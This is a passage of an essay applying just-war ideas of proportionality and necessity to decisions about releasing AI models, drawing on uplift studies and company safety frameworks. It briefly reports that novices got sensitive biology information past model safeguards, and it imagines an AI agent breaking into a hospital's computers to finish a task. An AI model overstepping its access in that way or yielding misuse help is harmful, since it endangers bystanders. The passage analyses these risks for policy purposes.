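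Even if Hurka is right, a company would find it hard to claim this sort of partiality. Its compatriots have not appointed it to protect them. Its directors have special duties to shareholders, but those duties concern money, and Hurka is weighing lives against lives. The company may owe its customers special care, but they have accepted some of the risk. Hurka argues that a state may favour its soldiers as citizens, but they volunteered for danger, and he thinks these two considerations roughly cancel out, so a soldier's life counts about as much as an enemy civilian's. By the same reasoning, a company's customers get no priority over strangers.

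A government that licenses a model has a better claim to give its citizens' lives extra weight, because protecting them is part of its job. The imagined release that would save 300 lives and kill 200 people failed when k was two, but it would pass if those saved were citizens, those killed were foreigners, and the government counted each citizen's life as one and a half. The benefits would then be worth 450 lives, against the 400 required. The weight of one and a half is invented. Hurka gives no figure, and says there is obviously no precise formula by which, for example, 2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours.

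National partiality matters less here for two reasons. Hurka requires a state to make serious efforts to reduce the harm to foreigners, so a government could not skip a cheap safeguard just because it mainly protects people abroad. The worst harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, would also kill citizens of the licensing country, so favouring those citizens would add weight to the harms as well as the benefits.

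### Harm that other people choose to do

Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, examines harms that an enemy inflicts only because one fights it. One example is the killing of thousands of Iraqi civilians by insurgents after the American-led invasion of 2003. Another comes from the Kosovo war. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, told the American secretary of state before the bombing of Serbia that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians in response.

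To isolate the question, Bazargan imagines a superpower that invades a dictatorship to stop ethnic cleansing. The invasion itself kills few civilians, but insurgents then murder many of their compatriots to deter them from cooperating with the occupiers. The invasion is proportionate if these murders don't count against it, but disproportionate if they count fully. Many release decisions have the same structure, since a model may do little damage until somebody misuses it.

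One answer is that enabled harm has no weight, because we are responsible only for what we cause, and nobody else causes a free person's choices. Bazargan rejects this view with an example in which we can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by enabling somebody else to kill a million. If enabled deaths have no weight, the second option does no harm that counts, so necessity not only permits it but requires it. Hurka similarly points out that, on this view, NATO could have gone to war over Czechoslovakia in 1968 knowing that a nuclear war would follow, and done nothing wrong. A developer that ignores misuse because "people, not models, commit crimes" has to accept both conclusions.

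At the other extreme, enabled harm has full weight, a view Bazargan attributes to McMahan. The deaths still weigh more heavily against the killer, who intends them, than against the enabler, who only foresees them. Holding the enabler responsible does not make the killer less responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. The same deaths count in both the insurgents' calculation and the superpower's.

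Hurka thinks it is at least questionable whether the deaths of suicide bombers should count fully. Bazargan replies that self-inflicted deaths should count for less anyway, so they are no reason to discount the murder of other people. Bazargan's own objection is that fully counting the harms an enemy does might rule out nearly every war. The Allies could have given in to Germany's demands and so avoided the harms it did while fighting them. If all those harms count fully against the Allies, even the war against Nazi Germany might be disproportionate.

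This objection is much weaker against counting a model's misuse in full, because would-be poisoners gain nothing when a developer withholds the model, whereas an aggressor gets what it wants if its victims give in for fear of retaliation. Withholding the model does deprive honest users of a useful tool because a few people would abuse it, but the assessment already counts that loss, since B includes the benefits they would have had.

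A third view gives enabled harm some weight, but less than harm one does oneself. The narrowest version Hurka describes discounts a harm only if the victim made the intervening choice, as a suicide bomber does. Another version also discounts harm when other people's choices merely affect how much damage one's act does. The bombing of Iraq in 1991 killed about 2,000 civilians at first, and many more died later, largely because it had damaged water filtration plants. Iraq's government could have prevented some of the later deaths by repairing the plants faster, so those deaths would count for less. A Soviet nuclear attack on NATO would have been a new source of harm, so this version would not discount it.

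If that version is right, the harm from the gravest misuse of a model counts in full. A company that ignores a warning to repair its software is like Iraq's government, because its neglect makes an existing danger worse. But someone who uses a model to make a pathogen starts a new process, much as the Soviet leaders would have.

Bazargan counts Hurka among the supporters of the discounted view, but Hurka says he has to leave the question unresolved. He knows of no abstract argument that favours one view over the others, and people disagree sharply about the cases. Critics say the sanctions on Iraq after 1991 killed 500,000 children. Defenders answer that Saddam Hussein was responsible for the deaths because he could have prevented them. Depending on how heavily those deaths are discounted, the sanctions were either entirely unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate.

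A developer that wants to discount harms from misuse also has to explain why it doesn't discount benefits that depend on other people. Hurka counts a benefit of war even if it depends on other people's good decisions, such as a decision not to start another war. Most of a model's benefits depend on other people's decisions too. A chemist has to decide to use the model to look for a drug, and a hospital has to decide to buy the drug. If the developer counts these benefits in full, it needs a reason to count only part of the harm that criminals choose to do with the model. The criminals' wrongdoing is a reason to blame them, but it does not by itself make the deaths they cause less important to the decision.

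This discount does not apply when a model does damage that no user asked for. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers to finish an innocent task, no criminal shares the responsibility with the people who built and released the agent.

### Duties that cancel the discount

Bazargan is sympathetic to discounting harms that we enable others to commit, but argues that some people are not entitled to the discount. Suppose the police have caught a murderer whose former associate, a much more prolific killer, is still at large. She hates him and knows him well. If the police arm and free her, she will probably find and kill him and then go on killing, but she will kill fewer people than he would have. Bazargan thinks the police may not do this, even though it would save lives, because their special obligation to prevent murders makes enabling one as bad as killing somebody as a side effect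 of their own actions.

Bazargan argues that an occupying army has a similar obligation to the people in the territory it holds, because it governs them. It has to count the murders that its occupation provokes at least as heavily as deaths it causes itself as a side effect. In his view, soldiers' lack of police training limits what they have to do, perhaps to armed patrols against the most serious crimes, but does not weaken the duty itself. The duty also holds when the occupation is illegitimate, since otherwise a tyrant could neglect his people on the ground that he had no right to rule them.

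The police example doesn't clearly show how much weight the deaths should have, because people may reject the bargain on the separate ground that police should never make deals with murderers. Still, it seems right that people who have taken on the job of preventing a harm cannot treat it as mostly someone else's responsibility.

It is less obvious that a developer has taken on such a job, because developers govern nobody. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of risky biological research with its Claude models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them voluntarily.

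Bazargan also says that an explicit promise to prevent a harm creates a special obligation. A developer that publicly promises to keep its model out of the hands of bioterrorists must therefore count the harm from their attacks in full. But if promises were the only source of this duty, a careless developer could discount that harm by promising nothing. A better basis for the duty is that the developer creates the danger and has more control over it than anyone else. A company that stores explosives has to guard them even if it never promised to. This goes beyond Bazargan's argument, but it rests on the same idea that a person's role can determine how much of an enabled harm they must count.

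The argument is simpler for a government that licenses a model, because it has a duty to protect its population from crime. On Bazargan's view, it should count misuse against its own residents in full. It has no such duty to people abroad, so it might discount their deaths as harms it only enabled, then discount them again because the victims are foreigners. A government that applied both discounts could end up almost ignoring these deaths, which is a good reason not to combine the discounts.

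Bazargan's treatment of bombing has an awkward implication for published weights. If the superpower only bombs from the air and destroys the local police force, it never governs the territory. It then has no special duty to protect the population, so the crimes that follow are discounted again. A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control. It can't refuse requests or close accounts, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards by retraining it. If the duty depended only on present control, publishing would end it, and the release that is hardest to control would get the most lenient assessment.

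Bazargan's answer to a different objection suggests a way to avoid this. An occupier might say it is doing everything it can to stop the terrorism. Bazargan replies that it could still withdraw, and that it enabled the very harms it knew it would have a duty to prevent. A developer that publishes weights is in a similar position. Unlike the bombing power, it has control when it decides, and it gives up that control knowing what may follow. If it has a duty to prevent misuse, publishing the weights does not cancel that duty, though it may breach it, so the misuse should still count in full.

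A developer that counts harms in full could still defend publishing a model's weights as necessary to prevent a sufficiently greater evil. Bazargan allows an occupier to act against its duty for the same reason.

### How much misuse a model enables

How much of this harm belongs in H depends on what people can do with a model that they could not have done without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. In one of the best tests of it, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

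The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no training in laboratory techniques. Together, their five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

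The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). But 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

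After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the central estimate, about 30 percent of the AI group's successes would depend on the AI, and this share would rise to about 62 percent at the top of the interval. At the bottom of the interval, AI would make success less likely.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models in that setting, but poor evidence that they had no effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But it tested only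 novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The models have also improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA and then used those. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues also found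 that the models had often given bad advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

If bad advice explains much of the result, the result gives little reassurance about a model released now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills.

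Uplift is much larger on tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A developer therefore cannot assume that controlling access to a model will nearly eliminate misuse.

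Evidence on newer models is thinner. In November 2026 the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work. Such a trial could easily miss a real difference, so it cannot justify entering zero in H. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

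Uplift also does not translate directly into deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the uplift, because a person who can make a virus still has to want to hurt people and find a way to spread it. The doubling may not be entirely due to uplift, since forecasters might treat such a result as a sign of wider changes in AI.

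Laboratory trials also don't measure how many malicious people would attempt an attack, or how many more would do so if a model made success seem likely. The organisers tell every participant to attempt the task, so the results show only how often people succeed once they try.

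## What the release should be compared with

Hong and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, whereas Reflection compared its Beam model with a model that was already available. A new model can add a lot to what people can do with the internet alone but nothing to what they can do with existing models. The estimate of H therefore depends on the baseline, which is the situation the developer compares with the results of a release.

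Two common defences of release also depend on what the release is compared with. One is that others will release a similar model anyway, so withholding this one would prevent nothing. The other is that somebody will lead the field, and the world will be safer if the leader is a careful developer. If either defence works, releasing a model that does a lot of harm may add very little to the harm that would have happened otherwise, or even reduce the total.

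### Baselines for a war

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka imagines a war that will remove a dictator but kill 10,000 civilians. If the dictator would otherwise have killed 100,000, the war saves 90,000 people on balance. People who are already dead don't count. *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* (Mellow 2006) quotes Hurka's remark that the number of civilians killed on September 11 is not the relevant one for the war in Afghanistan, because "their lives were already lost". Similarly, a developer whose model defends against hacking may count the attacks the model will stop, but not the damage hackers have already done.

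The simplest baseline is doing nothing about the threat, which McMahan uses when he first explains proportionality. This is clear enough for a person under attack, who would suffer the harm. But a state that stays out of a foreign massacre will do something else with its troops and money, and "doing nothing" doesn't specify which alternative to compare with intervening.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, writing about the Gulf War in 1991, proposed comparing a war with whatever the state would most probably do if it didn't fight. McMahan thinks one objection is decisive. Suppose a state would carry out a genocide if it didn't intervene abroad. Its intervention would then count as proportionate however much harm it did, as long as the genocide would have been worse. Hurka makes the same point with a state that has a trivial cause for a very destructive war and would otherwise fight an even more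 destructive one with no just cause. A developer could also exploit Kavka's baseline. Selling access to its model with poor safeguards would look like an improvement if it would otherwise publish the weights with none.

Mellow argues that the baseline must be moralised, meaning that it leaves out alternatives in which someone acts wrongly. A state then cannot justify its war by pointing to the genocide it would otherwise commit.

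Hurka thinks it is not enough to leave wrongdoing out of the comparison. He imagines two states considering identical wars. If they stay at peace, one will spend the money on welfare for its poor and the other on tax breaks for the rich, which do much less good but are not forbidden. If we compare each war with what the state would do instead, the first state's war is harder to justify because it gives up more good. Hurka sees no reason why a state that would do more good in peacetime should be less permitted to fight, so he compares every war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted, which is the same for both states.

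McMahan objects to Hurka's baseline, which compares war with the worst thing the state may permissibly do at peace. Suppose that is collecting debts from poor countries, and that the state would leave them uncollected if it went to war. The relief to the debtors would then count in favour of the war and help outweigh the deaths of bystanders, which seems arbitrary. McMahan also rejects two other moralised baselines. Using the permissible alternative that the state would most probably choose makes the result depend on the state's inclinations, and using the best permissible alternative turns proportionality into a demand to do as much good as possible.

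McMahan concludes that proportionality "does not require a comparison between entire possible worlds". It covers only the good and bad effects that an act causes, directly or indirectly, and preventing harm by others counts as a good effect. What the agent would have done instead is irrelevant. The debtors' relief therefore does not count, because the war merely keeps the state from collecting their debts.

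A lost opportunity can still make an act wrong, but for a different reason. Suppose a state can afford either to fight a war that would save 10,000 people from a massacre or to fight a disease and save 100,000. McMahan thinks the war could be necessary and proportionate but arguably still impermissible, because the state ought to fight the disease. Just war theory would then need an extra principle about more important goals. He doubts the law could include one, since holding states liable merely because they could have done even more good would be futile.

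The natural comparison for a release is a developer that keeps the model on its own computers and does nothing wrong. Hurka's baseline could be slightly lower, because the developer could lawfully rent those computers to a gambling site instead. The money that gamblers did not lose would then count in favor of the release. On McMahan's view it would not count, which seems right. But the sums are small compared with the harm that a rival's model might do.

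### What rivals would do

In the cases against Kavka, an agent cites its own future wrongdoing. Both defences of release rely instead on the conduct of other developers. A moral qualifier that excludes only the agent's own wrongs from the comparison therefore does not affect either defence.

A baseline that excluded everyone's wrongdoing would exclude too much. If the baseline for the war against the dictator left out his murders, the war would count as saving nobody, and no defensive war could be proportionate. A developer must therefore be able to include a rival's wrongful release in its baseline, at least when its own release would prevent some of the harm from the rival's. The table applies each baseline to the two defences.

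| Baseline | "Others will release it anyway" | "We would be safer leaders" |
|---|---|---|
| What this developer would probably do otherwise | Removes harm that rivals would do anyway | Counts harm the release prevents, but may also credit the developer for not doing worse itself |
| Doing nothing | Removes harm that rivals would do anyway | Counts harm the release prevents |
| Moralised, without this developer's wrongs | Removes harm that rivals would do anyway | Counts harm the release prevents |
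| Moralised, without anyone's wrongs | Removes nothing if the rivals' releases are wrong | Leaves no wrongful harm by rivals to prevent |
| Least beneficial permitted alternative | Removes harm that rivals would do anyway | Counts harm the release prevents |
| Only what the release causes or prevents | Does not by itself remove harm done with this developer's model | Counts harm the release prevents |

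McMahan's view is the most interesting answer to the first defence. If an intruder uses one company's model to shut down a hospital, that company's release helped to cause the harm, even if the intruder could have used a rival's model instead. The company enables the harm rather than inflicting it, but there are good reasons to count such harm in full. But the patients are no worse off than if the company had withheld its model. Counting the whole harm against the company reflects its part in what happened but overstates how much it could have prevented.

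### When replaceability changes the result

Suppose a release brings 600 units of benefit and does 500 units of harm. The ratio is 1.2, so the release fails if the benefit must be at least k = 2 times the harm. The developer replies that its rivals would soon supply 80 percent of both the benefit and the harm anyway. That leaves 120 units of benefit and 100 of harm that depend on its release, so the ratio is still 1.2 and the release still fails.

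People who say "others will release it anyway" often apply the point only to the harms. But if a rival's model would help the same criminals, it would probably help many of the same doctors and programmers too. When rivals would supply the share b of the benefits and the share h of the harms, the ratio for what the release adds is

(1 − b) × B / ((1 − h) × H)

The defence improves the ratio only if h is larger than b, that is, if the harms are easier to replace than the benefits.

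| Benefits rivals would supply | Harms rivals would supply | Benefits added | Harms added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 80% | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 90% | 120 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 95% | 120 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 80% | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |

Harms could be easier to replace than benefits if a criminal needs only crude help, available from an unguarded model, while a hospital needs a reliable product that only this developer offers. For the most capable models, the reverse is at least as plausible. Most honest customers could work nearly as well with the second-best model, but an intruder may be able to break into a well-defended network only with the best one. In that case the defence counts against release, as in the last row.

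The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the estimates when rivals would supply nearly everything. If they would supply 80 percent of the benefits and k is two, the release passes when they would supply at least 88 percent of the harms. At 85 percent the ratio is 1.6 and the release fails. At 90 percent it passes comfortably. Nobody can estimate to within a few percentage points what rivals will do and what criminals will do with the rivals' models, so a developer that wants to release could easily choose a figure that lets it pass.

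### Preventing a rival's harm

A developer's release duplicates a rival's harm if the same harm would have happened anyway with the rival's model. It prevents a rival's harm only if the rival's model does less damage because of the release. A developer that claims to be a safer leader is claiming to prevent harm, so it needs evidence that the release would change what the rival does or how people use the rival's model.

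A safer model prevents some kinds of harm much better than others. Suppose a rival's model would do 500 units of harm, 400 through deliberate misuse and 100 through accidents. A careful developer then releases a model that is five times safer, and half of the rival's honest customers switch to it. Among those customers, harm from accidents falls from 50 to 10. Malicious users stay with the rival because its model is easier to misuse. The release therefore prevents 40 units of harm, reducing the total to 460. If the developer had assumed that everyone would switch, it would have expected to prevent 400.

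The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If the rival rushes out its next model to win its customers back, the careful developer's release may increase the total.

Risk managers sometimes accept a new risk because they have made equal or greater reductions elsewhere. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) mention this idea as "globally at least equivalent" and find that AI companies' methods for judging a system's overall risk are still underdeveloped. The idea could support the case for a safer developer leading the field, but that developer would need to point to reductions it had actually brought about, not just a hope of influencing future regulation.

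A release that prevents harm may still be unjustified if the people it harms are not the people it saves. Suppose a release will cause 100 deaths but stop a rival's model from causing 120. If the 100 victims are among the 120 people the rival's model would have killed, the release adds no deaths and saves 20 people. If they would otherwise have lived, the release kills 100 people to save 120 others, and that ratio of 1.2 is too low when k is two.

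A developer can rarely know who the victims would be. If releasing the model lowers everyone's risk, Frick's reasoning about the vaccine supports the release, since each person has good reason to accept the change beforehand. But if the release makes customers in rich countries safer while exposing people elsewhere to new attacks, those people can still demand that the benefits exceed the harms by the required margin.

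### Five developers who each add nothing

Now suppose five developers have equally capable models, and releasing any one model would bring the full 600 units of benefit and do the full 500 units of harm. Releasing more would change neither total. Each developer expects the other four to release, so each counts zero added harm. All five release, and together they cause 500 units of harm.

Each developer's arithmetic is correct. If four of them are certain to release, the fifth can't prevent any harm by holding back, but its release also adds no benefit. Each release therefore satisfies B ≥ k × H, because both sides are zero. If we assess the five as a group and compare their releases with what would happen if they all held back, the benefits are 600 and the harms are 500. When k is two, the releases are disproportionate, because 600 is less than twice 500.

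A developer who uses this defence treats the other developers' conduct as fixed, although the five of them together control the result. If five factories each discharge enough poison to kill every fish in a river, someone has still killed the fish, even though each manager can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway.

McMahan's emphasis on what an act causes suggests one way to assign the harm. If people use the five models equally, each developer could count the 100 units of harm and 120 units of benefit from its own model. The five assessments would then add up to the real totals, and each release would fail the test when k is two. However, a developer that holds back alone gives up its revenue and saves nobody. This is a serious objection to requiring each developer to hold back whatever the others do. It is a much weaker objection to requiring each to be willing to hold back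 if the others will, and to help bring that about, because a developer that rejects a workable agreement can no longer say that its rivals leave it no choice.

### What company frameworks allow

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing or expected technology already makes possible. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks of Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Which risks are unavoidable depends on which developer is deciding. In the five-developer example, each company could avoid its own risk but not the risks posed by the other four.

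The policy also contains a version of the safer-leader defence. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument supports developing advanced models more directly than releasing them, because a company can do some of its safety research on an unreleased model.

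Anthropic's earlier promise depended less on what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the measures the company plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

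Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay now depend on how its competitors are doing. They apply to what it calls highly capable models, which could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall efforts, and delay until it can.

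Neither commitment applies when a competitor has a comparable model with weak protections, which is when the two defences are most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, the policy requires it to report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If low marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

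Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the models add little to the total risk. If all five developers in the example did this, each would report that it added no harm and that its model could do 500 units of harm. Outsiders could then see the problem, although the disclosures alone would not stop any release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It may do so only if it

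- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even when this clause is not invoked, its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who recommend whether to deploy a model, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

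Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way, so the clause may change.

Some company arguments about safety don't refer to rivals. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases for some risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. A developer could make one without mentioning anyone else's model, and a rival's recklessness would not strengthen it.

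Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, making its commitments depend more on competitors. A company that compares itself with its rivals and sets no limit on absolute risk can keep finding its own contribution acceptable as the total risk grows.

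### A baseline that moves with each release

Suppose developers agree that a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 25 units of harm to what existing models make possible. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each adds 20 units. All ten pass, though together they add 200 units. If the developers had measured every release against the world before the first release, the second would have failed, because the total would have reached 40 units.

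A real release can move the baseline in this way. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for it. But once people can use Astra, a rival can include it in its own baseline and conclude that a similar model adds little.

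Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Suppose a careless developer's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse, and a careful rival relaxes its own so that they stop 60 percent instead of 95 percent. The rival is still more protective than the careless developer. If malicious users prefer the careless developer's model anyway, the change may not increase overall risk much at first, so it could satisfy OpenAI's conditions. But if a government later shuts down the careless developer's service, those users will move to the rival, whose safeguards will let through 40 percent of their attempts instead of 5 percent.

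The same companies use fixed baselines for other purposes. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons refers to the specialists a team would need without the model, for example if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Both companies can therefore notice that danger has grown since a particular date, even though their rules on competitors let them compare a release with a more dangerous present.

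A baseline that never moved would eventually have the opposite fault of overstating the harm from a release. If anyone with a laptop could already get the same dangerous help from a downloaded model, withholding an equivalent model would protect nobody, but measured against a 2021 baseline, the developer would still be responsible for all the harm.

One compromise is to update the baseline only for changes that nobody can undo. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the baseline for every later decision has to include them. It would not include a rival's hosted model, because the rival can still restrict or withdraw it, and in some countries a regulator can order it to. The five developers therefore could not cite each other's hosted models as a reason to count zero harm. The first developer to publish dangerous weights could not claim zero harm either, because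 its own decision would make the danger permanent.

Total risk could still grow each time somebody published more dangerous weights. To prevent that, somebody would have to limit the total. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the individual companies, so an airline cannot fly less safely just because a competitor already does.

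### How soon the defence becomes true

If only irreversible releases change the baseline, the argument that "others will release it anyway" holds only once somebody has published the weights of an equally capable model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Suppose an open-weight model matches a leading closed model in most respects after three months but takes six to match its hacking ability.

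These gaps are short, which makes the defence more credible than it would be if they lasted several years. But the gap depends on the capability, and a developer that applied the three-month figure to a hacking model would count only half of the period in which its release makes a difference.

The delay can also affect benefits and harms differently. Suppose the release in the earlier example brings 600 units of benefit and 500 of harm over two years, and an open-weight model replaces it completely after six months. If both are spread evenly, a quarter of each depends on the release, which leaves 150 units of benefit and 125 of harm, and the ratio stays at 1.2. Harm from hacking may come earlier, because attackers gain most before maintainers repair the flaws the model can find. If half the harm comes in the first six months, the release adds 250 units of harm for 150 of benefit, and the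 ratio falls to 0.6.

An average gap in test scores does not show when criminals will have a usable substitute for a particular model. They may need time to learn to use another model, or may find that it fails at the one task they care about. The substitute might also arrive later if the developer withheld its own model, because other companies can train their models on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic treats this practice, called distillation, as a concern for more capable models. If a rival would catch up in six months only by copying the released model, the rival's release is partly an effect of the developer's. On McMahan's view, which includes indirect effects, the developer then has to count some of the harm from the rival's model as its own.

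## Choosing between full release, restricted release and delay

A release whose benefits outweigh its harms by the required margin may still be wrong, because a safer option might bring nearly the same benefits. Suppose a model finds flaws in the software that hospitals use, and releasing it to everyone would prevent far more harm than it caused. If fifty maintainers could make almost all the repairs on their own, giving the model to everyone else would mostly help intruders. Full release would be proportionate, because it is much better than withholding the model, but it would be unnecessary, because a release restricted to the maintainers would do almost as much good with much less harm.

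### One test or two

Hurka treats necessity as part of proportionality and permits a war only if its net outcome is better than that of every alternative, whereas McMahan treats necessity as a separate test. But both consider only alternatives that serve the same aim, and both take the chance of success into account.

The difference matters when more than one option is acceptable. If Hurka's formula applied to every option, not only war, a developer could choose a restricted release only if it had a better net outcome than full release. A developer that was more careful than the calculation required would then be acting wrongly, which is hard to believe. Hurka wrote the formula to limit wars, so he might not apply it this way.

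In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the philosopher Seth Lazar compares each harmful option with every less harmful one and asks whether the extra harm is justified. More than one option can pass this test. A defender who is reluctant to hurt his attacker may choose a milder, less reliable defence, and a developer may likewise choose a restricted release even if a wider one would also pass.

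Lazar thinks the necessity and proportionality tests nearly always overlap. If one of the options is to do no harm, any act that passes the necessity test must also be proportionate, because we have already compared it with doing no harm. The tests give different results when every option is disproportionate. In Lazar's example, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a man standing on a pressure pad. If the man keeps his foot on the pad, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. He ought to lift his foot, but a year in hospital is still out of proportion to a broken wrist.

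A developer could get into a similar position after a bad release. Suppose hospitals have come to rely on a faulty AI agent, so that patients are in danger whether the developer leaves it running or suddenly switches it off. The developer should choose the less dangerous course, but having no better option now does not show that the original release was proportionate.

### How much usefulness to give up for safety

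The simplest version of necessity requires people to use the least harmful means that could work. Lazar tests it on a defender who can either shoot an attacker dead or disarm her, which would break her rib. Shooting her has a 90 percent chance of saving his life, and disarming her has a 50 percent chance. The simple version requires him to disarm her, and would still require it if disarming her had only a 10 percent chance of saving him.

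On the other hand, letting him use whichever proportionate defence is most likely to work would be too lenient. If disarming had an 85 percent chance of working, that rule would let him kill her to gain five percentage points. Lazar concludes that no fixed threshold works and that one has to ask whether the extra protection justifies the extra harm. Harm to bystanders counts for more here than harm to the attacker. McMahan agrees that an act can be unnecessary if an alternative is only slightly less likely to succeed but would do much less harm to bystanders.

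A developer therefore cannot reject a restricted release just because it is less useful than a full one. Most of the people whom wider access endangers are bystanders, so it makes sense to apply the required margin k to the extra harm as well as to the total. If option 2 is more harmful than option 1, it passes only if

B₂ − B₁ ≥ k × (H₂ − H₁)

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable person would have. A defender who shoots because he doesn't know that a hidden button would raise a barrier has not broken the rule. A developer with months to look for a safer option has less excuse for overlooking one.

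### The procedure

The developer first lists its options, including delay and not running the model at all. It estimates the benefits and harms of each against the same baseline and drops any that are disproportionate. It then ranks the rest from least to most harmful and asks whether each step towards wider access adds enough benefit to justify the added harm.

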